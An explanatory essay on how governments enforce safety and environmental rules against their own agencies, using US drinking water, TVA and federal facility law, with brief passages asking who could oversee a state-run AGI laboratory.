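# How governments regulate their own agencies, and who could enforce safety rules on a state-owned AGI laboratory

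## What it means for a government to regulate itself

Governments run many of the hazardous activities they regulate. Public bodies operate water systems, power stations, hospitals and weapons plants, and most health, safety and environmental laws cover these bodies as well as private companies. Governments owned about 89 per cent of the 4,277 American drinking water systems that served 10,000 people or more in 2013, according to Konisky and Teodoro's *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2015). American drinking water regulators therefore mostly regulate other governments, and scholars of public administration have argued since the 1970s about how well that can work.

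An ordinary example is New Jersey's limit on PFOA in drinking water, which applies to both the investor-owned Middlesex Water Company and Ridgewood Water, which the village of Ridgewood owns. PFOA is one of the long-lasting industrial chemicals called PFAS, and the limit is 14 parts per trillion, averaged over four quarters. It covers "public water systems", meaning systems that serve the public, whoever owns them. The state's Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) issues a notice of noncompliance to any system that exceeds the limit.

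Middlesex and Ridgewood both exceeded the limit in 2021. A sample that Middlesex took in August showed 36.1 parts per trillion, which the City of Rahway (2021) had to report to its own water customers. Ridgewood exceeded the limit at 19 of its treatment plants between July 2021 and June 2022, according to Williamson (2022). It missed its one-year deadline in July 2022 at nine of the points where water enters its network, and it was still over the limits that October. By the end of June 2022, Middlesex Water Company (2022) was telling customers that its wellfield could again produce water within the standards. A year later it had a permanent plant, built under an administrative consent order, a settlement in which an operator accepts binding duties from its regulator (*Important Information about Your Drinking Water*, 2023). The plant cost $52 million (*Middlesex Water $52 Million Plant to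 Treat Ground Water for PFAS Compounds*, 2023). Middlesex and the chemical maker 3M also settled a class action by some 60,000 residential customers for $4.9 million, Hurdle (2025) reported, or about $80 each if split evenly.

The two histories don't show that New Jersey went easier on Ridgewood, since the village had 19 plants to deal with and Middlesex had one contaminated wellfield. Across the country, public water utilities do commit more health violations than private ones, 14 per cent more on average in the estimate of Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*. The two cases also show a difference in how utilities raise money. An investor-owned utility can raise capital and then ask a state commission for permission to recover the cost from customers, while a village has to find political support for higher bills among the voters who will pay them.

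### The terms

An operator runs the hazardous activity and must obey the safety rule, and a regulator sets or enforces that rule. Here the two utilities are operators and NJDEP is the regulator. NJDEP owns neither utility, so both are under external regulation, in which a body outside the department that owns the operator enforces the rules. Under self-regulation, the operator or the department that owns it sets and enforces its own safety rules. Ridgewood would be regulating itself if its village council chose its own PFOA limit and judged its own samples against it.

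Sovereign immunity is the rule that a government cannot be sued or fined without its consent, which it gives through a statute called a waiver. The rule did not matter in Ridgewood, because an American village has no such immunity against the state that created it. If the same contaminated wells were on an Army base in New Jersey, the state could fine the Army only if Congress had passed a waiver that covers fines, even if the state's limit applied there. American courts read waivers narrowly, so a statute requiring federal sites to comply with state rules does not by itself expose them to penalties for violations.

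### Four relationships

Which enforcement tools exist depends on who is regulating whom.

A higher government that regulates a lower one, as New Jersey regulates Ridgewood, has nearly all the tools it would use on a company. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, the main federal law on tap water, a regulator usually begins with a warning letter, a telephone call or a field visit. It can then take a formal enforcement action, which Konisky and Teodoro describe as a citation and fine, an administrative order, or a referral to the Justice Department for criminal charges. Higher governments also pay for much of what lower ones do and can attach conditions to the money. However, they cannot threaten to shut down a village's water system, because residents would still need water.

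A state may inspect a federal site such as a naval yard or a weapons plant, issue permits and orders, or go to court, but only as far as Congress has consented to each of these powers. The state's advantage is that it answers to different voters and a different chief executive, and nobody in Washington can order it to drop a case.

When one agency regulates another within the same executive, the regulator can inspect, issue notices and orders, negotiate agreements and, where a statute allows, assess a penalty. It usually cannot take the other agency to court. The US Justice Department concludes that one federal agency may not sue another. It relies on unitary executive theory, the view that the President controls all executive power, under which a suit between two agencies would have the same client on both sides. Britain's Health and Safety Executive cannot prosecute a Crown body, a department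 or agency that shares the legal status of the Crown. Instead, it issues a Crown censure, a formal record that it would have prosecuted if it could.

A state regulator and another federal agency have both challenged the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company that the US government has owned since 1933, over emissions from the same chimneys. In November 1999 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an order alleging that TVA had modified coal-fired units at nine plants without the permits and pollution controls that the Clean Air Act requires. EPA sued seven private utilities over the same kind of modifications, but it did not sue TVA. TVA appealed the order, and a federal appeals court decided that it was not a "final agency action", meaning a finished decision that a court can review. The dispute therefore continued without a ruling on whether TVA had broken the law.

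The dispute between EPA and TVA ended in April 2011, more than eleven years after the order. EPA's *Tennessee Valley Authority Clean Air Act Settlement* (2011) lists a compliance agreement between EPA and TVA and a separate consent decree among TVA, several states and citizen groups. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order, so a breach can bring the operator back before the judge. TVA's founding statute allows the corporation to sue and be sued, which makes it easier to sue than a military base. TVA agreed to install pollution controls that it expected to cost $3 billion to $5 billion. It also agreed to pay $10 million in penalties, of which $8 million went to EPA and the rest to Tennessee, Alabama and Kentucky.

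The last relationship is between a ministry and a state-owned enterprise, a company that a government owns or controls. As owner, the ministry can appoint and dismiss managers, set their targets, and approve or refuse investment. In principle, these powers are stronger than any fine. But the ministry also wants the electricity or steel the company produces, and if it enforces the safety rules too, the arrangement is self-regulation.

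Public ownership can also give a government less control than expected. Wilson and Richardson, in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985), compared three pairs of large electric utilities, one public and one private in each of California, Florida and Texas, at a time when officials in all three states were pressing for energy conservation. State commissions or other public bodies regulated the private companies, while appointed boards overseen by city councils set policy for the public ones. The private companies did more to promote conservation. Southern California Edison had 500 people working on conservation and managing demand, while an official at the city-owned Los Angeles Department of Water and Power called conservation "counterproductive to unit costs". A city official said that the department hoped the city's energy plan would go away. Wilson and Richardson concluded that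 public ownership seemed, if anything, to shield managers from political pressure. Their evidence comes from six utilities and a set of interviews, and it concerns a policy goal, not a safety rule. The public utilities in Jacksonville and San Antonio also had spare generating capacity, which gave them little reason to sell less power. The comparison cannot separate the effect of ownership from the effect of having an outside commission, which might matter more to someone designing oversight.

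### Wilson and Rachal's doubt

The best-known statement of the problem is *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson, a political scientist at Harvard, and Patricia Rachal. Despite its title, the essay is about external regulation, in which a policy's success requires that "one government agency modify the behavior of another". Wilson and Rachal thought that even efficient and responsive agencies might fail at this.

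*Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) sets out four reasons others have given for why government agencies are harder to regulate than private organisations. First, a regulator often cannot cut off an agency's funds. The federal government can put pressure on private hospitals through the Medicare and Medicaid payments they depend on, but Veterans Administration hospitals had their own appropriation from Congress, and the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) was funded by its earnings and bonds. Second, public agencies have competing goals that they can cite in their defence. TVA existed to supply cheap power, and the Boston Housing Authority responded to complaints about housing code violations by citing its duty to keep rents low. Third, a regulator can cancel a company's contract or take the company to court, but it has no control over another agency's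 budget, staff or structure. Fourth, agencies are independent of one another, so each can find allies elsewhere in government, and the separation of powers keeps judges from settling their disputes.

They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible," so people who want more public regulation might do better to leave daily operations in private hands.

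Koppell's main objection was that Wilson and Rachal looked only at public bodies, so their examples could equally mean that government has trouble regulating anyone. He also doubted some of their contrasts between regulating public and private bodies. Withholding payments from a private hospital is blunt and politically improbable, and regulators of private industry have competing goals too, as the Federal Aviation Administration did when it had to promote airlines and keep them safe. He then coded 16 published case studies, eight of public and eight of private bodies, and found no stark difference overall. Courts were active in half of the public cases and a quarter of the private ones, the opposite of what Wilson and Rachal's argument suggests.

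That is four cases against two, and Koppell himself warned heavily about the numbers. The four public cases with active courts concern a city housing authority, San Francisco's schools, transit agencies and public schools generally. In the one case of a federal agency regulating another federal body, the EPA and the TVA, he coded the courts as passive. The objection and the original claim may therefore both be right, but about different relationships. A judge can discipline a school district far more readily than one arm of the federal executive can bring another before a judge. Konisky and Teodoro have since supplied the comparison that Koppell complained was missing. Their much larger data set shows that public bodies broke two environmental laws more often than private firms did and were penalized less often.

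### Durant and the Tennessee Valley Authority

Wilson and Rachal used TVA as one of their examples of failure. Robert Durant, a political scientist, studied it more closely and was more hopeful. His dissertation, *EPA, TVA and Pollution Control* (Durant 1981), which preceded his 1985 book on the subject, followed EPA's attempts during the 1970s to apply two policies to TVA's power stations. TVA complied relatively quickly with the policy on thermal pollution, the discharge of heated water, but resisted the one on sulphur dioxide from its chimneys for years.

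The regulator, the operator and the decade were the same in both cases, so a general inability of government to regulate itself cannot explain the difference. Among the factors Durant found important were how closely a rule bears on the agency's mission, how many parties have to act together, and whether the theory behind the rule is sound. Mission seems to explain much of the sulphur dioxide case. TVA settled that dispute by consent decree after citizens sued, and GAO, in *TVA's Clean Air Settlement With EPA* (1980), put the cost of compliance at $6.063 billion over the remaining lives of ten plants. More than half of that was the extra price of better coal, so the rule conflicted directly with TVA's purpose of supplying cheap electricity.

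Durant concluded that federal agencies "can be made distinctly vulnerable to public regulation". He also thought an agency's resistance to regulation might do less harm than people usually assume. In a possible example reported by GAO, the audit office of Congress, the Tennessee Valley Authority cancelled a plan to put scrubbers on its Cumberland plant after errors turned up in the air quality model that had justified them.

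It is debatable how far this answers Wilson and Rachal. Konisky and Teodoro call Durant "ultimately optimistic" but note that his evidence also supports the prediction that public agencies will fight rules through courts and legislatures more readily than firms do. Durant urged extreme caution in generalising from one comparative case. On both occasions, the pressure that led to a judge's order against TVA came from outside the federal executive, from citizens in the 1970s and from states and citizen groups in 2011. His optimism seems best justified where the law lets such outsiders go to court.

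### The questions a designer must answer

Making a public body follow a safety rule requires settling five questions. Their order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

1. Does the law bind the body? A rule may exempt public operators outright, or cover them without waiving the immunity that protects them.
2. Who may enforce it? If the only enforcer is a sister agency, it will probably have to negotiate. States, citizens and independent prosecutors can do more, provided that a statute lets them in.
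3. What sanction hurts? A fine on a public agency falls on the public that the regulator serves, and nobody believes a threat to close the Navy.
4. Who sees the facts? New Jersey learned of the PFOA in Middlesex's wells from the quarterly sampling that it requires of water systems. A regulator with no right to samples, records or entry depends on what the operator chooses to report.
5. Who can overrule the regulator? TVA lost in court over the Tellico Dam, which it was building in breach of the Endangered Species Act, and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

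Proposals for a government-run project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, raise all five at once. The state would own or direct the operator, write the safety rules and employ whoever enforces them. Secrecy would limit who sees the facts, and the leaders who ordered the project could also have the power to overrule its regulator.

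## Measuring whether public bodies break the law more often than private firms

The five questions would matter less if public bodies already obeyed safety rules as well as private firms do. American air and drinking water law is a good place to check, because thousands of public and private operators do the same job under the same rules, and the EPA records who breaks them.

Konisky and Teodoro used both sets of records. Under the Clean Air Act, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. They chose these industries because their public and private facilities run in much the same way, unlike, say, a city incinerator and a company's aluminium smelter. Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied the 4,277 utilities that served 10,000 people or more, from 2010 to 2013.

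An air facility could receive either or both of two marks in any year. "General noncompliance" meant that EPA or a state had found it breaking some rule, perhaps only a procedural one. "High-priority violator" meant that it was failing its core duties, usually by exceeding a pollution limit, and often persistently. About 11 per cent of the plants and hospitals received the first mark and about 5 per cent the second. Konisky and Teodoro counted two kinds of violation by water utilities. A health violation is a contaminant above its limit or a missing treatment step, and a monitoring violation is a failure to take samples, report them or tell customers about them. The average utility had 0.15 health violations and 0.69 monitoring violations a year.

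They then used regression to estimate the effect of public ownership, holding other recorded differences fixed. The air model accounted for the facility's size as a polluter, whether it was a plant or a hospital, and its inspections, penalties and compliance in the year before. The water model accounted for the source of the water, whether the utility bought it from a wholesaler, the population served, a rough measure of age, and the previous year's violations and penalties. Both models also included the racial make-up, poverty, income and unemployment of the surrounding county, and separate terms for each state and year so that a strict state or a bad year would not be mistaken for an effect of ownership.

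### The size of the gap

| Outcome | Coefficient on public ownership (standard error) | Ratio, public to private | Average in the sample | Gap for a typical operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air: general noncompliance | 0.14 (0.07) | odds × 1.15 | 11% | +1 percentage point |
| Air: high-priority violator | 0.25 (0.07) | odds × 1.28 | 5% | +1 percentage point |
| Water: health violations | 0.48 (0.13) | rate × 1.62 | 0.15 a year | +0.02 a year |
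| Water: monitoring violations | 0.55 (0.11) | rate × 1.73 | 0.69 a year | +0.18 a year |

The coefficients are logarithms, so a coefficient of 0.48 means a ratio of *e*^0.48, or 1.62. The air models are logistic regressions, so their ratios are ratios of odds. A facility with an 11 per cent chance of noncompliance has odds of 11 to 89, and multiplying those odds by 1.15 raises the chance to about 12.4 per cent. The same method, applied to the odds ratio for high-priority violators, raises a 5 per cent chance to about 6.3 per cent. The first of these results is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold, while the other three are well within it.

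The water models are negative binomial regressions, which suit counts that are mostly zero, and their ratios apply directly to the yearly number of violations. Konisky and Teodoro report that public utilities commit 14 per cent more health violations, but the coefficient in the same model implies 62 per cent more. They get the 14 per cent by dividing 0.02 by the national average of 0.15. The 0.02, which appears in their table, is the gap for an otherwise average utility in Colorado in 2013, which had few violations to begin with.

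Both percentages are correct, but judging how much to worry requires the counts. If the ratio of 1.62 applies to the national average, a private utility has about 0.10 health violations a year and a public one about 0.16, or one every ten years against one every six. For monitoring violations, the figures are about 0.4 and 0.7 a year. The relative gap in water is large, but the absolute gap is small for health violations and noticeable for paperwork and sampling.

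The air model controls for whether a facility was in compliance the previous year. A facility that was out of compliance last year had roughly 50 times the odds of being out of compliance this year. Because the model compares facilities with the same status the year before, it removes part of any lasting tendency of public facilities to violate more often. Konisky and Teodoro note that this should make the ownership gap look smaller, and the gap remained when they dropped the control.

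When they included every facility that must report under the Clean Air Act, not just power plants and hospitals, the coefficients for public ownership stayed positive but were no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the variety of facilities in the larger group, which is plausible, but it also means that the air result rests on two industries. The water results contain a minor inconsistency. The article's text and table disagree on the direction of the effects of groundwater and utility size, though not of ownership.

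### What regulators do after a violation

The second half of the study looked only at operators that had broken the rules. Among violating power plants and hospitals, public ownership made almost no difference to whether the regulator took any punitive action, which could be as mild as a notice of violation (coefficient −0.01). But a public violator's odds of being fined were about three-quarters of a private violator's (coefficient −0.30). Konisky and Teodoro put the gap at five percentage points, or about 20 per cent, which implies that regulators fined roughly one private violator in four and one public violator in five.

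The air records leave out cases that regulators referred to the Justice Department or its state equivalents. EPA sued private utilities but gave TVA only an order, and suits like these would not appear in the records. The true difference in treatment may therefore be larger than the fines suggest.

The evidence for water is weaker. Public utilities with violations were about three percentage points less likely than private ones to face a formal enforcement action, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Konisky and Teodoro argue that the result still counts because their data cover nearly every utility, not a sample. That is a fair defence of the estimate as a description of 2010 to 2013, but the estimate is a poor basis for predicting what a regulator will do next year.

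Formal action is rare whoever owns the water system. EPA's *Providing Safe Drinking Water in America*, the latest national compliance report in the agency's June 2026 list, reports that 40,982 systems broke at least one rule in 2023. Regulators opened a formal action against 2,398 systems and an informal one against 27,149. Most of those regulators were states with primacy, the delegated authority to enforce a federal environmental law within their borders. The published summary doesn't break the figures down by owner, so they don't show the gap between public and private systems.

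### Why other studies disagree

Fu, Liu and Swallow (2020), in *Effectiveness of Public versus Private Ownership*, used nearly all of the same EPA database, covering 317,587 systems between 1988 and 2017. Comparing systems within the same state and year, they found that public systems had 0.0057 more health violations a year than private ones, which agrees with Konisky and Teodoro, but 0.094 fewer monitoring violations, which is the opposite of what Konisky and Teodoro found.

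Most of this disagreement comes from size. Under American law, a "public water system" can be a campground, a petrol station or a coffee shop with its own well. Private owners, few of them water companies, held about three-quarters of the systems that Fu and colleagues studied. The pattern held when the three economists restricted the data to community systems, which serve the same residents all year, but many of these are tiny, such as a mobile home park with a well.

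Their model also has a separate term for public systems serving more than 50,000 people, and adding it to the general effect of public ownership gives a different result for large systems. Among these, public ones had about 0.05 more health violations and about 0.14 more monitoring violations a year than private ones. Both figures are close to Konisky and Teodoro's estimates for utilities serving over 10,000. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the monitoring figure shrinks to about 0.02 when the comparison is within the same municipality, and only 184 of the large systems were not wholly government-owned. The direction, though, fits a simple explanation, that small private owners are bad at sending in samples and large private companies are good at it.

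Two other papers support that account. *Not a Drop to Drink?* (2018) covers 168,823 water systems from 2010 to 2014 and finds that compliance improves faster with size among private systems than among public ones. *Approximating Community Water System Service Areas* finds that private systems in Virginia were 90 per cent more likely than public ones to have monitoring violations, but that ownership made no detectable difference to health violations. The Virginia sample of 662 systems includes many very small ones, which some of the national studies excluded.

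*The effects of ownership and benchmark competition* (Wallsten and Kosec, 2008) is the usual citation for the view that ownership doesn't matter. Using data on every community water system in the country from 1997 to 2003, Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership does not generally affect compliance, while comparison with other utilities, which they call benchmark competition, is associated with fewer violations. Most community systems are small, so this is roughly what the size account would predict, with the good records of large private companies partly offsetting the poor records of small private owners. Konisky and Teodoro dispute Wallsten and Kosec's summary of their results, saying that the tables contain several differences between public and private systems, and that these broadly match Konisky and Teodoro's findings after allowing for the different methods.

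By contrast, Allaire, Wu and Lall's *National trends in drinking water quality violations* (2018), which used several decades of the same federal records, is listed in Sorensen Montoya's *Privatization and Quality* (2024) among the studies that link private ownership to fewer violations. On health violations, the studies that find a difference show public systems doing worse. The disagreement is mostly over monitoring and small systems.

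The different periods probably explain less. When Fu and colleagues let each year have its own average, the health gap fell only slightly, from 0.0119 to 0.0107. That test would not show whether the gap widened or narrowed over thirty years.

The most recent national study, by Segrè Cohen, Slavik and colleagues in *Risk Analysis* (2025), mapped drinking water violations and social vulnerability by county rather than by operator. Hotspots of "water injustice", their score for unequal access to safe water, were more often in areas with fewer private systems, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Study Identifies U.S. Hotspots for Drinking Water Quality Violations* (2025). The system with the most reported violations belonged to a local government in Wyoming County, West Virginia. But county-level data cannot show which type of owner was responsible, and the researchers told The New Lede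 that their paper favours neither public nor private ownership (*Study reveals US hotspots for poor water quality and "water injustice"*, 2025).

*Why Work With a Water Company?* (2026), an infographic from the private water companies' trade body, NAWC, cites both Konisky and Teodoro and Allaire, Wu and Lall in its notes. An earlier fact sheet (NAWC 2023) went much further than either study, claiming that member systems in Pennsylvania had violation rates between 14 and 660 times lower than other owners' systems. Konisky and Teodoro's ratios are below two. Some of the difference must come from which systems are compared, since NAWC's members are not a cross-section of private owners, and the other owners include small private ones, such as a corner shop with a well.

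### Rival explanations

Public bodies may break more rules partly because they work in poorer places. In *Water Works*, Keiser, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that drinking water was more polluted in low-income areas and that federal loans to water systems reduce the pollution. In Fu and colleagues' models, the public-private gap in health violations was 0.0107 a year before accounting for location, 0.0057 among systems in the same state and 0.0039 among systems in the same municipality. Location therefore accounts for nearly two-thirds of the gap. Konisky and Teodoro's county data are a cruder measure of poverty, because a public hospital may serve a much poorer population than the county average.

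Public bodies may also break the law more often because governments are providers of last resort. A company can decline to buy a failing water system or to run a hospital for people who cannot pay, but a city often can't. None of these data sets measures this directly, though the controls for source water, size and county poverty capture part of the effect. For hospitals, the effect would have to come through their finances, because the emissions come from boilers rather than patients. Selection may also work in the opposite direction, since some cities sell their water systems after putting off repairs for years, which moves some of the worst systems from public to private ownership.

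Public bodies also differ greatly from one another. In *Inefficiencies in Local Infrastructure*, Bodéré, Brancaccio and Kang (2026) studied municipal water utilities in California and found higher pollution, and less response to public investment aid, where electoral competition was weaker. An average gap between public and private owners can hide a wider gap between cities, depending on whether their politicians fear losing office.

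Under-reporting is the hardest problem, because a violation enters the database only if somebody reports it. Konisky and Teodoro suspect that the records understate violations by public bodies, because state officials may go easier on fellow public servants. If so, the true gap is larger than the measured one. A 2011 GAO audit found that states under-report water violations to EPA, but it found no systematic bias in what they leave out. For air violations, where under-reporting is likely to be worst, Konisky and Teodoro ran simplified models that allow for undetected violations, and the results were similar.

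Fu and colleagues suspect that some private owners skip samples they expect to fail, so the health violations never appear in the records. A bad sample can lead to an order to replace pipes, and missing one is less likely to bring a penalty. States issued administrative orders for 8.8 per cent of violations of contaminant limits and 4.0 per cent of monitoring violations. In the comments attached to the records, the economists found many private systems that had missed a required sample and never sent it in. If owners often skip samples for this reason, part of the recorded gap in health violations between public and private systems is not real. Fu and colleagues say they don't believe public water is less safe, but they did not test their suspicion about the skipped samples.

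The suspicion that utilities skip samples to hide bad water is more convincing for small systems than for large ones. In Konisky and Teodoro's study, large private utilities had fewer health violations than public ones but also fewer monitoring violations, which one would not expect if they were skipping samples. Missed monitoring is still a serious problem. EPA reports that in 2023 about 20 per cent of all American water systems failed a monitoring or reporting requirement, while 4 per cent had a recorded health violation.

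### What a causal estimate would need

All of these studies compare operators that have rarely switched between public and private ownership. In Fu and colleagues' data, fewer than one per cent of systems changed ownership between 1988 and 2017. To isolate the effect of ownership, researchers would ideally observe the same pipes and wells under both kinds of owner.

Sorensen Montoya studied 49 municipal systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that cities sold to private companies between 2001 and 2022. She compared the change in each system after its sale with the change over the same years in about 3,000 municipal systems that stayed public, giving more weight to those that most resembled the ones sold. This difference-in-differences design assumes that the systems sold would have changed in the same way as the others if they had stayed public.

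After a sale, violations fell by about 1.4 a year, of which 1.1 were monitoring violations. The drop in health violations was 0.12 and only weakly significant, and it disappeared in the smaller group of systems for which she also had test results. But in those test results, her index of contamination, the average of each contaminant reading divided by its legal limit, fell by 20 per cent after privatisation, or 30 per cent for the contaminants that pose an immediate danger. The average reading was about 16 per cent of the limit, so most of this improvement happened in water that was already legal.

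The estimated fall of 1.4 violations is larger than the 1.2 that the average system in her sample had to begin with, so the systems sold must have been on course to do much worse than average. Cities may sell after a bad run, and bad runs tend to end even without a sale. Her main defence is that the two groups moved together in the five years before the sales. This helps, but a modest difference would be hard to see with 49 systems.

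It is also unclear whether private ownership was what mattered in these sales. The buyers in her data are often much bigger than the cities that sold to them, and eleven of the 49 systems merged into a larger one nearby. Her results held when she left those eleven out, but the rest still gained a larger owner's engineers and credit. The University of Cape Town's *Water Economics and Politics Seminar Series* lists preliminary findings that violations fall when water systems consolidate, with no detectable change in costs or bills. Private systems may also charge more. In Pennsylvania in 2020, 4,000 gallons a month cost $35.77 on average from a municipal system and $62.62 from a private one. A city that could charge as much might comply just as well.

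One study of 49 sales is not enough to show how much ownership itself matters. A better test would include sales whose timing was unrelated to a system's recent record, as well as cases where cities bought systems back. It would also include mergers in which the owner stayed public, to separate the effect of size from that of ownership. Someone other than the operator would take the samples, since every result so far depends on what operators send in.

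Konisky and Teodoro's data include few federal operators, which are the closest match to a national laboratory. Most of their public operators are local, including 302 of the 346 public power plants and 3,605 of the 3,797 public water utilities. The federal government owned 15 of the plants, 49 of the hospitals and 73 of the utilities. The compliance gap between public and private operators also appeared for these federal operators under both laws. The enforcement results were mixed when Konisky and Teodoro split them by level of government, which they attribute to the small numbers. Comparing compliance before and after a sale will not supply the missing evidence, because Congress does not sell naval bases to test whether private owners comply better. For federal agencies, the evidence has to come from the statutes and from particular disputes.

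## Enforcing environmental law against US federal agencies

Nearly every major American environmental statute requires federal bases, laboratories and power stations to meet federal, state and local rules as private sites do. The argument has been over what happens when they don't. The Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities*, a summary for Congress that predates the Supreme Court's main decision on the subject, describes the question as "what remedies are available, and to whom".

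An enforcer can act against a federal agency only if Congress has waived the government's immunity for the particular remedy (a permit, an order or a fine) and a federal court will hear the enforcer's case. States often lack the waiver, and the Justice Department prevents EPA from suing other federal agencies.

### What Congress has consented to

In the early 1970s Kentucky required every source of air pollution to hold a state permit, and federal sites, including Fort Knox and several TVA power stations, refused to apply. Kentucky relied on the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required federal agencies to comply with state pollution requirements "to the same extent that any person is subject to such requirements". In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the sites had to meet Kentucky's emission limits but did not need its permits. A state that issues permits can stop a base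 from operating until it accepts the state's conditions, and the justices would not assume that Congress had given states that power without saying so clearly. On the same day, in *EPA v. California*, they reached the same result for permits to discharge waste into rivers.

A permit turns a general rule into limits, sampling requirements and deadlines for a particular plant. Without one, Kentucky had a rule that bound Fort Knox but no site-specific terms to enforce against it.

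Congress quickly changed the law to require federal agencies to get permits. It put this requirement in the new hazardous-waste law, the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), in October 1976, and added it to the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act in 1977. The sections on federal agencies in all three laws also mentioned sanctions, but none made clear whether these included ordinary fines.

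Ohio sued the Energy Department over its plant at Fernald, which processed uranium for nuclear weapons, and asked for civil penalties for past violations of the water and hazardous-waste laws. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had consented to coercive fines against federal agencies under both laws, but not to punitive ones. If a judge orders a plant to repair a leaking tank by June and sets a fine of $10,000 for each day it is late, the fine is coercive, because the plant can avoid it by doing the repair. A fine for having let the tank leak last year is punitive, because nothing the plant does now will reduce it. Three justices thought that the Clean Water Act allowed punitive fines as well.

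After the decision, a federal site that broke Ohio's rules risked a state fine only if it then disobeyed a court order to comply, whereas a private company would have been liable from the first day of the violation.

Congress reversed the RCRA half of this ruling within six months. The Federal Facility Compliance Act of October 1992 made federal sites liable under RCRA for civil and administrative penalties, whether punitive or coercive. Congress made a similar change to the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 but has never done so for the Clean Water Act. Whether a state can fine a naval yard for spilling a solvent may therefore depend on whether the solvent leaked from a storage drum or ran out of a pipe into the harbour.

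The table shows who can currently fine a federal site for a past violation. The EPA column is based on EPA's *Overview of the Enforcement Process for Federal Facilities*, and the state column is based on the statutes and court decisions.

| Law | EPA | States |
|---|---|---|
| RCRA (hazardous waste) | Yes | Yes, since 1992 |
| Safe Drinking Water Act | Yes | Yes, since 1996 |
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Disputed; appeals courts disagree |
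| Clean Water Act | No | No, except to enforce a court order |
| Toxic Substances Control Act | Generally no | Lead-paint rules only |
| Pesticide and chemical-reporting laws | Generally no | No clear waiver |

Courts have disagreed about whether the Clean Air Act lets state and local governments fine federal agencies. Its section on federal facilities contains the phrase "any process and sanction", which the Supreme Court read narrowly in the Clean Water Act, but lacks that act's further sentence limiting which penalties the United States must pay. In 1999 the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan upheld a state fine on an Army ammunition plant. In 2003 the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama ruled against the city of Jacksonville, which had sought penalties from the Navy.

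### Why EPA does not sue the Army

In 1983 lawyers in an EPA regional office concluded that EPA could sue the Energy Department for breaking RCRA. A House subcommittee asked whether they were right. The Justice Department replied in *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985) that no court could hear such a case.

The Constitution lets federal courts decide only real disputes between opposing parties. The Justice Department reasoned that a suit between EPA and the Energy Department would not be one, because the President can fire the heads of both. It also reasoned that the Constitution makes the President responsible for carrying out the law, so a judge who decided how two of his agencies should do so would be taking over his job.

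The regional lawyers had cited several Supreme Court cases with the government on both sides. The department answered that none involved two agencies whose heads the President could dismiss at will. Some concerned independent commissions, such as the Interstate Commerce Commission, where private railroads were the real opponents. In *United States v. Nixon*, the President had a personal stake in withholding the evidence, so he could not be trusted to settle the matter himself. This reasoning does not cover agencies whose heads a president may dismiss only for stated causes. *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, bears on how many such agencies there can be.

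The Justice Department was more permissive about fines that need no judge. *Administrative Assessment of Civil Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (1997) settled a dispute between EPA and the Defense Department by concluding that EPA could fine the military under the Clean Air Act, at that time by up to $25,000 for each day of violation. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal questions for the executive branch, would not read a statute as letting one agency bring enforcement proceedings against another unless Congress had clearly intended it. In 1994 it had found no clear statement of that intent in the Fair Housing Act, so the housing department could not proceed against other agencies. But the Clean Air Act's definition of the "persons" whom EPA may penalise had included federal agencies since 1977, and the House committee had written that it meant to allow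 sanctions against "any Federal violator".

The Office answered the remaining constitutional objection by following a fine through each stage. The military can ask for a hearing, consult EPA's Administrator before the fine becomes final, and take the dispute to the President. If it still doesn't pay, the Act directs EPA to ask the Attorney General to sue for the money, but the Attorney General may decline. Even an Attorney General who thought the fine was deserved would not sue, because the court could not hear the case. The executive branch would instead decide internally that the military owed the money.

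EPA can lawfully fine a federal agency because the President can cancel the fine. The fine may still do some good, because it puts a violation on record and forces the operator either to pay or to ask somebody senior to take its side. EPA's policy is also to publicise enforcement against federal sites, and it forbids its staff to bargain over press releases in a settlement.

### Orders, agreements and the budget office

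Where a statute gives EPA full powers over federal sites, it can negotiate a settlement, order a site to comply by a set date, or file a complaint proposing a penalty. The site has 30 days to answer a complaint and can have a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who hears cases. Under laws that do not give EPA those powers, such as the Clean Water Act, it sends a notice of noncompliance identifying the violation and then negotiates a Federal Facilities Compliance Agreement, a schedule of repairs that both agencies sign. EPA cannot set this schedule without the site's agreement.

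Limits on federal spending complicate both routes. The Anti-Deficiency Act bars federal officials from committing money they have no authority to spend, so EPA's orders and agreements require the site to request any extra funds. Most environmental statutes excuse a violation if the President asked Congress for the money and Congress refused, a situation EPA describes as extremely rare.

If the two agencies cannot agree, they can bring in a mediator. A 1978 order by President Carter, still in force, lets EPA refer an unresolved dispute to the Office of Management and Budget, and legal disputes between agencies can go to the Attorney General. The budget office also reviews what the Army may ask Congress to spend on repairs, so it may prefer the cheaper option. It does not have to show anyone outside the executive branch how it reached its decision.

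EPA has a stronger position at federal sites contaminated enough to be on the National Priorities List of Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic sites. The law requires the agency responsible for such a site to make an interagency agreement with EPA, and EPA chooses the remedy if the two cannot agree. Citizens may sue to enforce these agreements. The Congressional Research Service described EPA as "largely confined to jawboning" at federal sites, with the hope that states and private individuals could enforce the agreements and orders that EPA could not.

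*TVA v. Whitman* (2003), the appeal over EPA's order about TVA's coal-fired units, shows why EPA might need that help. The Clean Air Act attached heavy penalties to disobeying an order, even though EPA could issue one on its own finding without a neutral hearing. The judges thought it unconstitutional to punish anyone merely for disobeying such an order, so they held that the order had no legal force by itself. TVA could ignore it until EPA proved the underlying violation in a federal trial court.

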